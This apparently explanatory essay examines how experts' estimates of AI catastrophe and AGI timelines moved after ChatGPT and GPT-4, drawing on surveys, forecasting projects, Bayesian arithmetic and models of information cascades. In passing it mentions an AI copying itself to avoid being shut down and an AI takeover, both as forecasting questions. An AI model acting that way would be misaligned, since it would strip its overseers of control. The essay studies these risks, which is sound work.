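The closest thing to a matched panel covers two months of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risks, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

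Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. From 1 April to 31 May the two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

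| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell, but these changes were too small and mixed to mean much.

Three of the six participants who lowered their estimates cited the political response to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made a slowdown of AI research more likely. This participant mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures, apparently the one-sentence statement on extinction risk published the day before the project ended. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from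 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which had been missing from the original estimate. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

The same people answered the same question each time, so a change in sample or wording cannot explain the fall. But the group was very small, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the participants. Two months of discussion with sceptics may also have lowered some estimates.

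The dates matter even more because the project began eighteen days after GPT-4 came out, so the starting figures already reflected whatever the participants had concluded from its abilities. If a safety researcher's estimate rose from 15% to 25% in March and fell to 20% in May, the project would have recorded only the fall. The project is evidence of how participants reacted to the public and political response that followed GPT-4, but it cannot show whether their risk estimates were higher or lower than before ChatGPT.

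### The public alarm

The belief that risk estimates rose comes largely from a few famous people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, called for a pause on training more powerful systems in March 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate, made later in 2023, of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Both men signed the May statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

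Hinton and Bengio both changed their views, but neither seems to have published a catastrophe probability before 2022. In May 2023, Hinton described a change in his timeline. Bengio's 20% estimate has no earlier figure to compare it with, so the size of his change is unknown.

Later lists of p(doom) figures don't establish whether researchers' estimates rose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's figure as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20%. These roughly match the independent impression and the all-things-considered estimate, respectively, that he gave together in June 2024, so putting them in order of date could wrongly suggest a large rise or fall.

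Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the May statement, gave estimates both before and after the releases. *The three main doctrines*, using figures from Wikipedia, reports that his estimate rose from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. His odds went from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, which is far larger than any change in the adversarial collaboration. At least one leading safety researcher therefore became much more pessimistic, but these figures don't show how many others did.

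Signatures are even weaker evidence of how estimates changed. Someone who had thought since 2015 that the risk was 20% could sign the May statement without changing their mind. Their concern might not have been public earlier because in 2015 there was no such statement to sign and few journalists would have called. The names show how many prominent people were willing to express concern in public, and that number can grow quickly even if their estimates don't change.

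### Moves in both directions on the forums

Online forums give a better view of people's reasons. In the year or so after GPT-4, safety researchers and others who follow the subject reported how their p(doom) had changed, and some of the most informed had lowered theirs.

One researcher lowered his estimate of the probability of catastrophe from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously. His timelines had not changed, and the only new ability that had surprised him was handling images. Another researcher also lowered his estimate because of the change in public debate, but only moderately, since his timelines had also shortened.

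A third writer thought one bad scenario had become less likely, in which the big companies insist that AI is safe and governments believe them for too long. His reasons included Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, the good reception of the pause letter, and some progress in understanding how neural networks work. The new systems did not change his view, because they were close to what he had predicted.

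Someone replied that the same events had made him more pessimistic. Most of his hope had rested on AI stopping short of human level or humanity handling the risk exceptionally well. By spring 2023 he thought both had become much less likely, and this outweighed the worst future being ruled out. The first writer agreed that those two outcomes were unlikely, but he had given up on them by 2021. The two agreed about what had happened, but their estimates moved in opposite directions because they had started with different expectations.

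Others raised their estimates because of the technology. One had assumed that making an AI pursue goals in the world would take elaborate engineering, but hobbyists built crude agents from language models within weeks. In the same thread, a sceptical reader complained that people kept raising p(doom) because timelines were shorter, without asking whether language models were safer than the kind of AI they had feared. These models had learned a great deal of human common sense, and sudden self-improvement seemed harder for them.

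We can't tell from the posts whether more people raised or lowered their risk estimates, but the posts show that even people who had thought about risk for years drew different conclusions from the releases.

### How shorter timelines affect risk

A simple formula gives the amount by which a shorter timeline should raise someone's estimate of catastrophe. Divide the future at some year, say 2040, and the total risk is

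total risk = (chance AI arrives before 2040 × risk if it does) + (chance it arrives later × risk if it does)

Suppose a researcher thinks AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives before 2040 and a 10% risk if it arrives later, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment and pass laws. She gives a 30% chance that it arrives before 2040, so her total risk estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%. Then GPT-4 comes out and she doubles the chance of early arrival to 60%, which raises her total to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%, or 16%.

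A very large change in her timeline has added three points to her risk. In general, if the two conditional risks stay fixed,

change in total risk = change in chance of early arrival × (risk if early − risk if late)

So shorter timelines raise the total risk only to the extent that early AI is more dangerous than late AI. For her total to double from 13% to 26%, she would have to think early AI carries a 43% risk and late AI carries none.

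A three-point rise would have been hard to detect in the AI Impacts surveys because their margin of error is about three points. The flat averages are therefore consistent with researchers taking their shorter timelines seriously and thinking that early arrival was somewhat more dangerous. They are much less consistent with shorter timelines having sharply raised risk estimates.

Other answers in the surveys are consistent with this. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it is that technological progress becomes explosive within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the median answer was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median chance that AI is vastly better than humans two years after HLMI was 10% each time. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when HLMI will arrive, but not much about what happens next.

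The adversarial collaboration also suggests that differing views on when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about risk. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities would do little to change either group's estimate. One of the most informative questions was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and a high bar exam score is much weaker evidence of those abilities.

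The deadline in the question also matters. A researcher who moves the arrival of AI from 2050 to 2040 has no new reason, from the dates alone, to think extinction by 2100 is much more likely, because AI arrives well before 2100 either way. But her estimate of near-term risk can rise sharply. In the worked example, the risk from AI arriving before 2040 doubles from 6% to 12%, while the risk from later AI falls from 7% to 4%. A researcher in this position has good reason to be more alarmed about the next fifteen years even though her p(doom) has hardly moved, which may explain some of the contrast between the public warnings and the surveys.

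### What a political response can cancel

The example has kept the two conditional risks fixed, but they were also changing in 2023. Governments that had ignored the subject began to plan regulation. If the researcher thinks this lowers the risk from early AI from 20% to 15%, her total returns to 13%, cancelling the effect of the shorter timeline. If she thinks it lowers that risk to 12%, she is less worried than she was before GPT-4.

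| Researcher's view | Chance of AI before 2040 | Risk if before 2040 | Risk if later | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 30% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Shorter timeline only | 60% | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Shorter timeline, modest political response | 60% | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Shorter timeline, stronger political response | 60% | 12% | 10% | 11.2% |

If the response makes early and late AI safer in the same proportion, a cut of only about 19% in both risks would be enough to offset the shorter timeline. For comparison, the concerned group's median estimate in the adversarial collaboration fell by 20% in two months, although only half of those who lowered their estimates gave politics as the reason.

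An estimate that falls because of expected regulation depends on what governments go on to do. The participant who lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% was counting on at least the EU and the US to adopt rules that meaningfully reduce the risk. The forum writer who welcomed the new attention from governments still thought the most likely outcome was regulation too weak to work, because companies would water it down or because competition with China would lead governments to abandon it.

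## How one release can move many estimates through shared evidence

When many researchers see the same release, each multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio they assign to it, so the effect on an estimate depends partly on where it started. Suppose three researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 50%, and all agree that a new release is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their odds all triple, which raises their estimates to about 6%, 25% and 75%. The increases differ in percentage points but are equal in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because tripling the odds always adds 1.10 to the log odds.

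| Prior | Log odds before | Log odds after | New probability | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −2.79 | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25 points |

The gap between the most and least worried researchers grows from 48 to 69 percentage points, although they saw the same evidence and agreed about its strength. The average estimate rises from about 21% to 35%, and more than half of that rise comes from the researcher who started at 50%.

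Weaker evidence can leave low estimates almost unchanged. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises an estimate from 40% to 50%, but raises a 5% estimate only to about 7%. A worried safety researcher and a fairly relaxed machine-learning researcher may therefore have learned the same thing from GPT-4, even if only the safety researcher's estimate visibly moved.

### How the same release can drive people apart

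People can also agree on what a system does but disagree about the likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on their other beliefs. Two researchers might both start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks the main danger is that advanced AI will arrive before anyone is ready. She considers GPT-4's scores three times as probable if catastrophe lies ahead as if it doesn't, and moves to 25%. The other has mostly feared machines that cannot grasp what people want. He considers a model that follows instructions in plain English only half as probable if catastrophe lies ahead, and moves to about 5%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her estimate is now nearly five times his.

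A release can also change one kind of estimate without changing another. One commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* concluded from ChatGPT that AI was riskier, but not that it would come sooner. The commenter already expected AGI between about 2032 and 2042, but had hoped that models like GPT would be too incoherent to produce good training data for their successors, which would push developers toward a more principled method that also made alignment easier. After ChatGPT, it seemed more likely that developers could manage without such a method.

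### How surprising the releases were

A result that everyone expected gives people little reason to change their estimates, so it helps to know what they had predicted. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) collects forecasts made before the releases. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

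| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on that test than they had, and he believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

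By mid-2022 he had adjusted. He forecast the scores for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. For someone who followed these tests, the big surprise came before ChatGPT, and the following year's progress was roughly what a well-informed person expected.

Forecasts of practical abilities look much worse. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Cotra and Piper point out that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did these things within months. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that judges credited ChatGPT with five of the survey's milestones less than four months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected to wait:

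- 5 years for sorting lists of numbers much longer than any in training
- 4 years for answering simple factual questions
- 5 years for answering open-ended factual questions
- 10 years for answering questions with no settled answer
- 9 years for explaining an AI's moves in a computer game

The respondents had less to learn from ChatGPT than these misses suggest, because they also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, though the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2025, though it had been doing so since 2021. Of the nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2022 forecasts, three had been reached before the survey opened. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with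 the actual order.

The 2016 respondents predicted that AI would be able to write the history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, while the 2022 respondents predicted 2025. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", whatever the current year is. The forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half as much as it would have if respondents had always chosen the same distance.

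Someone who had guessed in this way learned from ChatGPT that AI was further along than they thought, and that their old forecast had been based on little evidence. The sensible response is to make a new forecast from scratch, which can be far from the old one even if ChatGPT itself was fairly weak evidence.

### What informed people still had to learn

Matthew Barnett wrote *Updating my AI timelines* shortly after ChatGPT came out. He had earlier tried to get dialogue out of GPT-3 models and often got incoherent or superficial replies. A reader asked whether ChatGPT was progress at all, or only revealed abilities that skilled prompt writers could already get from GPT-3. Barnett answered that he had learned from ChatGPT that GPT-3 was stronger than he thought, and that hardly anything else from a language model had changed his mind as much. But he attributed the change to his own earlier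 ignorance, not to major new abilities in GPT-3.5.

The same release can move someone's estimate much further if they know little about the older models. Suppose two people each give a 30% chance that HLMI arrives before 2040. One has tested the older models thoroughly and would have given ChatGPT's performance a 95% chance if HLMI arrives before 2040 and a 90% chance if it arrives later. The ratio of those two chances is 1.06, which raises her estimate from 30% to 31%. The other has read only headlines and would have said 60% and 20%. His ratio is 3, which raises his estimate to 56%. Most of his change comes from catching up on evidence that was available months earlier.

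A few readers tested whether ChatGPT really was no better than its predecessors. One found that an older model often failed a puzzle about two people throwing rocks at the same window, while ChatGPT handled it well. Another retried the older models and found that they solved the rock puzzle but failed one about a slow policeman chasing a fast thief. ChatGPT was probably somewhat better, but a couple of puzzles aren't enough to measure by how much.

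GPT-4 is a stronger example of new evidence, since no other public model had its abilities in March 2023. As a grantmaker, Cotra heard from many researchers who had used ChatGPT but were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning.

However, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI researchers do the same, insiders may have overreacted to ChatGPT and underreacted to the MATH results a few months earlier.

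### Why a rational estimate has no predictable drift

If a researcher can predict that the next release will make her more worried on average, she already has a reason to be more worried today. Her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each of them:

current probability = (chance of seeing the evidence × probability if she sees it) + (chance of not seeing it × probability if she doesn't)

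Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks some result is 60% likely if catastrophe is coming and 20% likely otherwise. She then gives the result a 24% chance. If it occurs, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 25%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to about 5.3%. The weighted average, 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, is 10%, her starting estimate.

This rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose someone's estimate is 1%, the chance that it ever reaches 2% is *q*, and she stops revising it if it does. Her final estimate is then at least 2% with probability *q* and at least zero otherwise, so its average is at least *q* × 2%. That average must equal 1%, so *q* is at most 50%.

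In the same way, she should put the chance of her estimate ever reaching 10% at no more than 10%. In general, the chance that an estimate ever grows by a factor of *k* is at most 1/*k*. Her chance of reaching 2% can be as high as 50% only if her estimate otherwise falls to zero. If the most reassuring news she can imagine would leave her at 0.5%, her chance of reaching 2% is at most one in three.

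The limit applies to each person separately. Suppose a hundred researchers all start at 20%. Each should see at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. If they were all watching unrelated evidence, it would be extremely unlikely for all hundred to reach it. But if they are watching the same releases, all hundred could reach it together as often as one time in four. A large joint rise therefore doesn't mean that many people reasoned badly.

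The rule also allows them to predict the direction of their next revision. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of someone who thought in January 2022 that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of news would probably favour Macron and raise the estimate to 63%, but bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%. This forecaster should expect the estimate to rise, and it may well keep rising for months.

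A rational person can also grow steadily more worried about AI. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who believes that either researchers will solve alignment at some unpredictable moment or catastrophe will follow. Each month without a solution slightly raises this person's estimate of the risk, and a convincing solution would sharply lower it. The small rise is likely and the large fall is unlikely, so they balance out to an expected change of zero.

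Harmless releases can lower an estimate in the same gradual way, but usually by very little. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine, in which someone is undecided between the theory that each new weapon sent there carries a 2% risk of Russia using a nuclear weapon and the theory that there is no such risk. After three deliveries without disaster, the probability of the dangerous theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. By the same arithmetic, three AI models that did no great harm would barely reassure someone who had put the risk from each at 2%.

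### Carlsmith's argument that people should worry in advance

In May 2023, less than two months after GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the no-drift rule to people who become frightened with each new model. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues roughly as follows:

1. We can already predict that AI will improve a great deal in the coming years.
2. Gut feelings lag behind explicit beliefs, so a danger that someone fully expects may not feel real until it arrives.
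3. The probabilities people give depend partly on their gut, so these will rise when better AI arrives, even if it is the AI they predicted.
4. People usually judge better once they can see the technology up close.
5. A rational estimate already includes what its owner expects to think later, so these people should raise their estimates now.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from Carlsmith's own experience. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but some part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. He had a similar reaction to a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel that he might be living in a simulation, although he had agreed months earlier when a friend predicted such simulations.

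To show how this distorts an estimate, Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 feels distant, so they guess that they would put the chance at only 20% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, and they arrive at 18%.

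This person would make bets that they later regret. For example, they might agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. The sale is for $30 and happens only if GPT-6 is scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, so the sale looks like a $10 profit. But when GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50, so by their own estimate they lose $20.

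Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warranted if he were actually facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

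The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Someone who is afraid of flying will estimate a higher chance of a crash once aboard, but shouldn't raise the estimate beforehand, because the fear on the plane is no better informed. Carlsmith accepts this and says that when to trust a future self is a matter of judgment. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have much more data by then. He also thinks the principle has to work in both directions, so if he finds advanced AI less frightening than he expected, he should trust that reaction too.

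#### When rising worry is a fault

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect the evidence to reassure them, since they think the truth is reassuring. If they keep becoming more worried, they have reason to doubt their earlier estimates. But Carlsmith describes an exception, which he got from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimated risk of death will then rise to 10%, although they still expect to live.

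A person who thinks AGI is likely, but probably safe, is in a similar position. Each year of progress removes some of the chance that AGI never comes, so their risk estimate rises slightly. This happens only if there is little early evidence of whether the AGI will be safe, just as the people in the boat can't hear how big the waterfall is.

The exception allows only modest rises. Confirming that there is a waterfall can raise the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, certainty that advanced AI was coming would have raised his estimate by a factor of 1/0.65, from 5% to about 7.7%. He raised it to more than 10%, so shorter timelines alone can't explain the change. The limit is lower for people who already consider advanced AI nearly certain. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put its probability at 90%, so seeing it arrive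 should raise that person's risk estimate by only about a ninth, unless it also taught them something new about the danger.

#### Replies to the argument

People who give a probability have rarely worked out what future evidence they expect. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to give the probability that the next president is a potato. The person first says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. The stated probability rises ten-billion-fold in a few seconds because the person had no precise number in mind. Grace suggested that estimates also fluctuate because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days.

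The no-drift rule can also do harm if people use it to defend an old mistake. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right might hesitate to say so, because under the rule they had at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith thinks they should just say "oops" and adopt the better number.

A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* suggests that a person whose worry keeps rising may be counting the same evidence again each time it convinces another acquaintance. Carlsmith advises people whose estimates rise steadily to raise them further now, but someone who has counted evidence repeatedly has already gone too high and should lower their estimate. The record of estimates would look much the same whether the person had updated too little or too much.

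### Testing whether beliefs move too much

Economists have found a way to check for irrational revisions without knowing what evidence people saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They define two quantities for a probability *p* that changes over time:

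movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

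Someone who keeps revising their estimate without becoming more certain is revising it too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

An estimate can change often and still pass the test. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person's p(doom) might change by one percentage point in most weeks. Someone who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, and each one-point change adds only 0.0001 to the movement. They could make such a change every week for 17 years before their total movement reached 0.09, the amount they should expect.

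Applying the test to safety researchers' p(doom) would take far more data than exists. The test needs repeated answers from the same people to the same question, so the AI Impacts surveys can't be used. Augenblick and Rabin also advise using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A change from 10% to 25% contributes 0.0225, so reaching 3 would take over 130 such changes. The largest revision in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, from 60% to 30%, contributes only 0.09.

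The changes would also have to come from series of beliefs that are independent of each other. If 130 researchers all revised their estimates because of GPT-4, their revisions would amount to little more than one independent observation. Researchers would need to forecast many separate questions over several years, ideally questions whose answers become known.

Even then, the test would be a poor way to check whether people react too slowly. It mainly detects estimates that drift toward 50%, and Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one particular answer. They also prove that no single sequence of small changes can show that someone updated too little, since a rational person could easily produce the same sequence.

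### Whether Metaculus users reacted too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought the move to an earlier AGI date on Metaculus was a clear case of forecasters reacting slowly. In a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, he complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and suggested that Metaculus users might do better by predicting what their own forecast would later be.

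Lewis answers that a steady trend is poor evidence of irrationality, because many rational forecasts produce one. This is right in general, but time alone would have moved the AGI date *later*. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, each year without it makes the expected date one year later. The date moved earlier in 2022, so there must be some other explanation, such as new evidence or a correction of earlier mistakes.

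Over the longer record, the forecast for weak AGI moved in both directions. By Alexander's account, it began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, regained about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped again around April 2022 to an even earlier date. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much by comparison. This looks more like overreaction to GPT-3, followed by a correction that went too far, than like slow reaction to growing evidence, which would have moved the forecast steadily in one direction.

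It's hard to prove even that. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of forecasts of an expected date could come from a rational person, unless we know how uncertain the person was at the start. A rational forecaster would expect the squares of the changes to add up to no more than the initial variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Three swings of 22, 15 and at least 15 years have squares that add up to 934 or more, so a rational forecaster would expect this much movement only with an initial standard deviation of at least 31 years. That is wide for a date about 35 years away, but possible, since a constant yearly chance of AGI would give a standard deviation of 35 years. Metaculus also reports the median of a changing crowd, so the calculation is only a rough check.

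The forecasters' own explanations are more useful. In the comments Alexander collected, one user said that Google's PaLM had confirmed that larger models keep improving, and that even a predictable result removes some uncertainty. This justifies only a modest update, because someone who was already 80% sure that the trend would continue could multiply their probability of early AGI by at most 1.25 on seeing it confirmed. A leading forecaster on the site thought the community had been badly out of line with the field beforehand.

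Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered a different explanation for the timing, which was that dramatic releases prompt people to revisit neglected forecasts and rethink the arguments. He had not touched his own forecast on this question for about two years before returning to it in April and May 2022. If many users did the same, PaLM and Gato explain why the forecast date moved earlier that spring, but users could have done much of the reasoning behind the change before then.

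Showing that forecasters learn slowly requires a track record on many questions with known answers. Lewis suggests checking whether forecasts on the same question become more underconfident with each revision. The closest evidence is from the benchmark contests, where superforecasters underestimated progress in 2021. According to Cotra and Piper, they did so again in the 2022 tournament on existential risks. Repeated misses in the same direction are a much better sign of slow learning than a falling line on a chart. A different group of forecasters made these misses, but it seems likely that many Metaculus users also gave too little weight to the progress of language models before April 2022.

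People who had short timelines all along can't claim to be better forecasters merely because the crowd later moved toward them. Lewis imagines ten events, each of which the crowd correctly gives a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine happen, and in those nine cases the crowd gradually moves toward the overconfident forecaster. But the overconfident forecaster is so much further off on the tenth that the crowd still scores better overall, with an average error of 0.180 against 0.196.

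## How estimates spread through deference, herding and cascades

A researcher who had no time to test GPT-4 could learn from a well-informed colleague who had tested it and become more worried. Economists have modelled this kind of learning since the early 1990s. Their best-known result is that sensible people who watch one another can all make a mistake they would have avoided by pooling what they knew.

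*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private hint. All the hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person sees this, and her own hint cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

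If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have known about two hints for B and one for A. He would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him.

### How a cascade forms

In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this leads a group to the wrong choice.

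In the simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. Everyone can see the earlier choices, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. In this example, signals are right 70% of the time and the crop is good.

1. The first person follows her signal, so she adopts the crop with a probability of 70%.
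2. The second person can tell from her choice what her signal was. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have adopted the crop, the third person knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was too. Together these outweigh one unfavourable signal, so she adopts the crop whatever her own signal is.
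4. The fourth person knows this, learns nothing from her choice, and also adopts the crop. So does everyone after him.

If the first two people choose differently, their signals must have been opposite, and the third person decides as if she were the first.

| First two signals | Probability | Both adopt | Both reject | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 49% | 49% | – | – |
| Right, wrong | 21% | 10.5% | – | 10.5% |
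| Wrong, right | 21% | – | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong, wrong | 9% | – | 9% | – |
| Total | 100% | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |

After two people, there is a 19.5% chance that everyone else will wrongly reject the crop. When the first two differ, the process begins again with the same chances, so the probability that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%.

One person relying only on her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a thousand others choose hardly helps. If people had shared their signals and gone with the majority, a group of eleven would have been wrong about 8% of the time, and a group of 101 less than 0.01% of the time.

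The order of the signals also matters. Everyone adopts the crop if two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, and everyone rejects it if the order is reversed.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second person should defer to her, and so should all the others. The whole group then relies on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions a remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where the most senior judges voted last.

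### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model on students in an experiment published in 1997. An urn held either two balls marked A and one marked B, or the reverse. Each student privately saw one ball, a signal that was right two-thirds of the time. The students then guessed in turn which mix the urn held, hearing all the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where the draws made them possible, and some were wrong. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the experiment.

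People who make the same guess as those before them might still have guessed differently if their own evidence had been strong enough, so a run of identical guesses doesn't prove there is a cascade. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore had participants reveal their beliefs as well as their choices. Outside a laboratory, it is much harder to find out what someone would have said without hearing from others.

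### Why cascades break easily

People in a cascade are never very sure that they are right. In the crop example, two adoptions are about three times as likely if the crop is good as if it is bad, so the third person gives it a 75% chance of being good before considering her own signal. The thousandth person starts from the same 75%, because the 997 choices in between added no information.

A small amount of public news can therefore end a long cascade. If an agricultural institute publishes one unfavourable result, no more reliable than a single private signal, the next person's estimate drops to 57%. An unfavourable signal of his own would then make him reject the crop, so he goes back to using his own evidence.

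Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible cascade in a village in New Mexico. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse.

Public news also makes wrong cascades less likely to last. When signals are right 75% of the time, the group has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

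A new AI model is public evidence about timelines, and usually much stronger evidence than one researcher's private hunch. A cascade toward late dates could therefore have collapsed within weeks of PaLM or ChatGPT, and many people would have seemed to change their minds at once. A mistaken cascade toward early dates would have been hard to sustain through repeated releases. The releases were much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe, so a cascade in p(doom) could have lasted longer.

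### Why probabilities reveal more than choices

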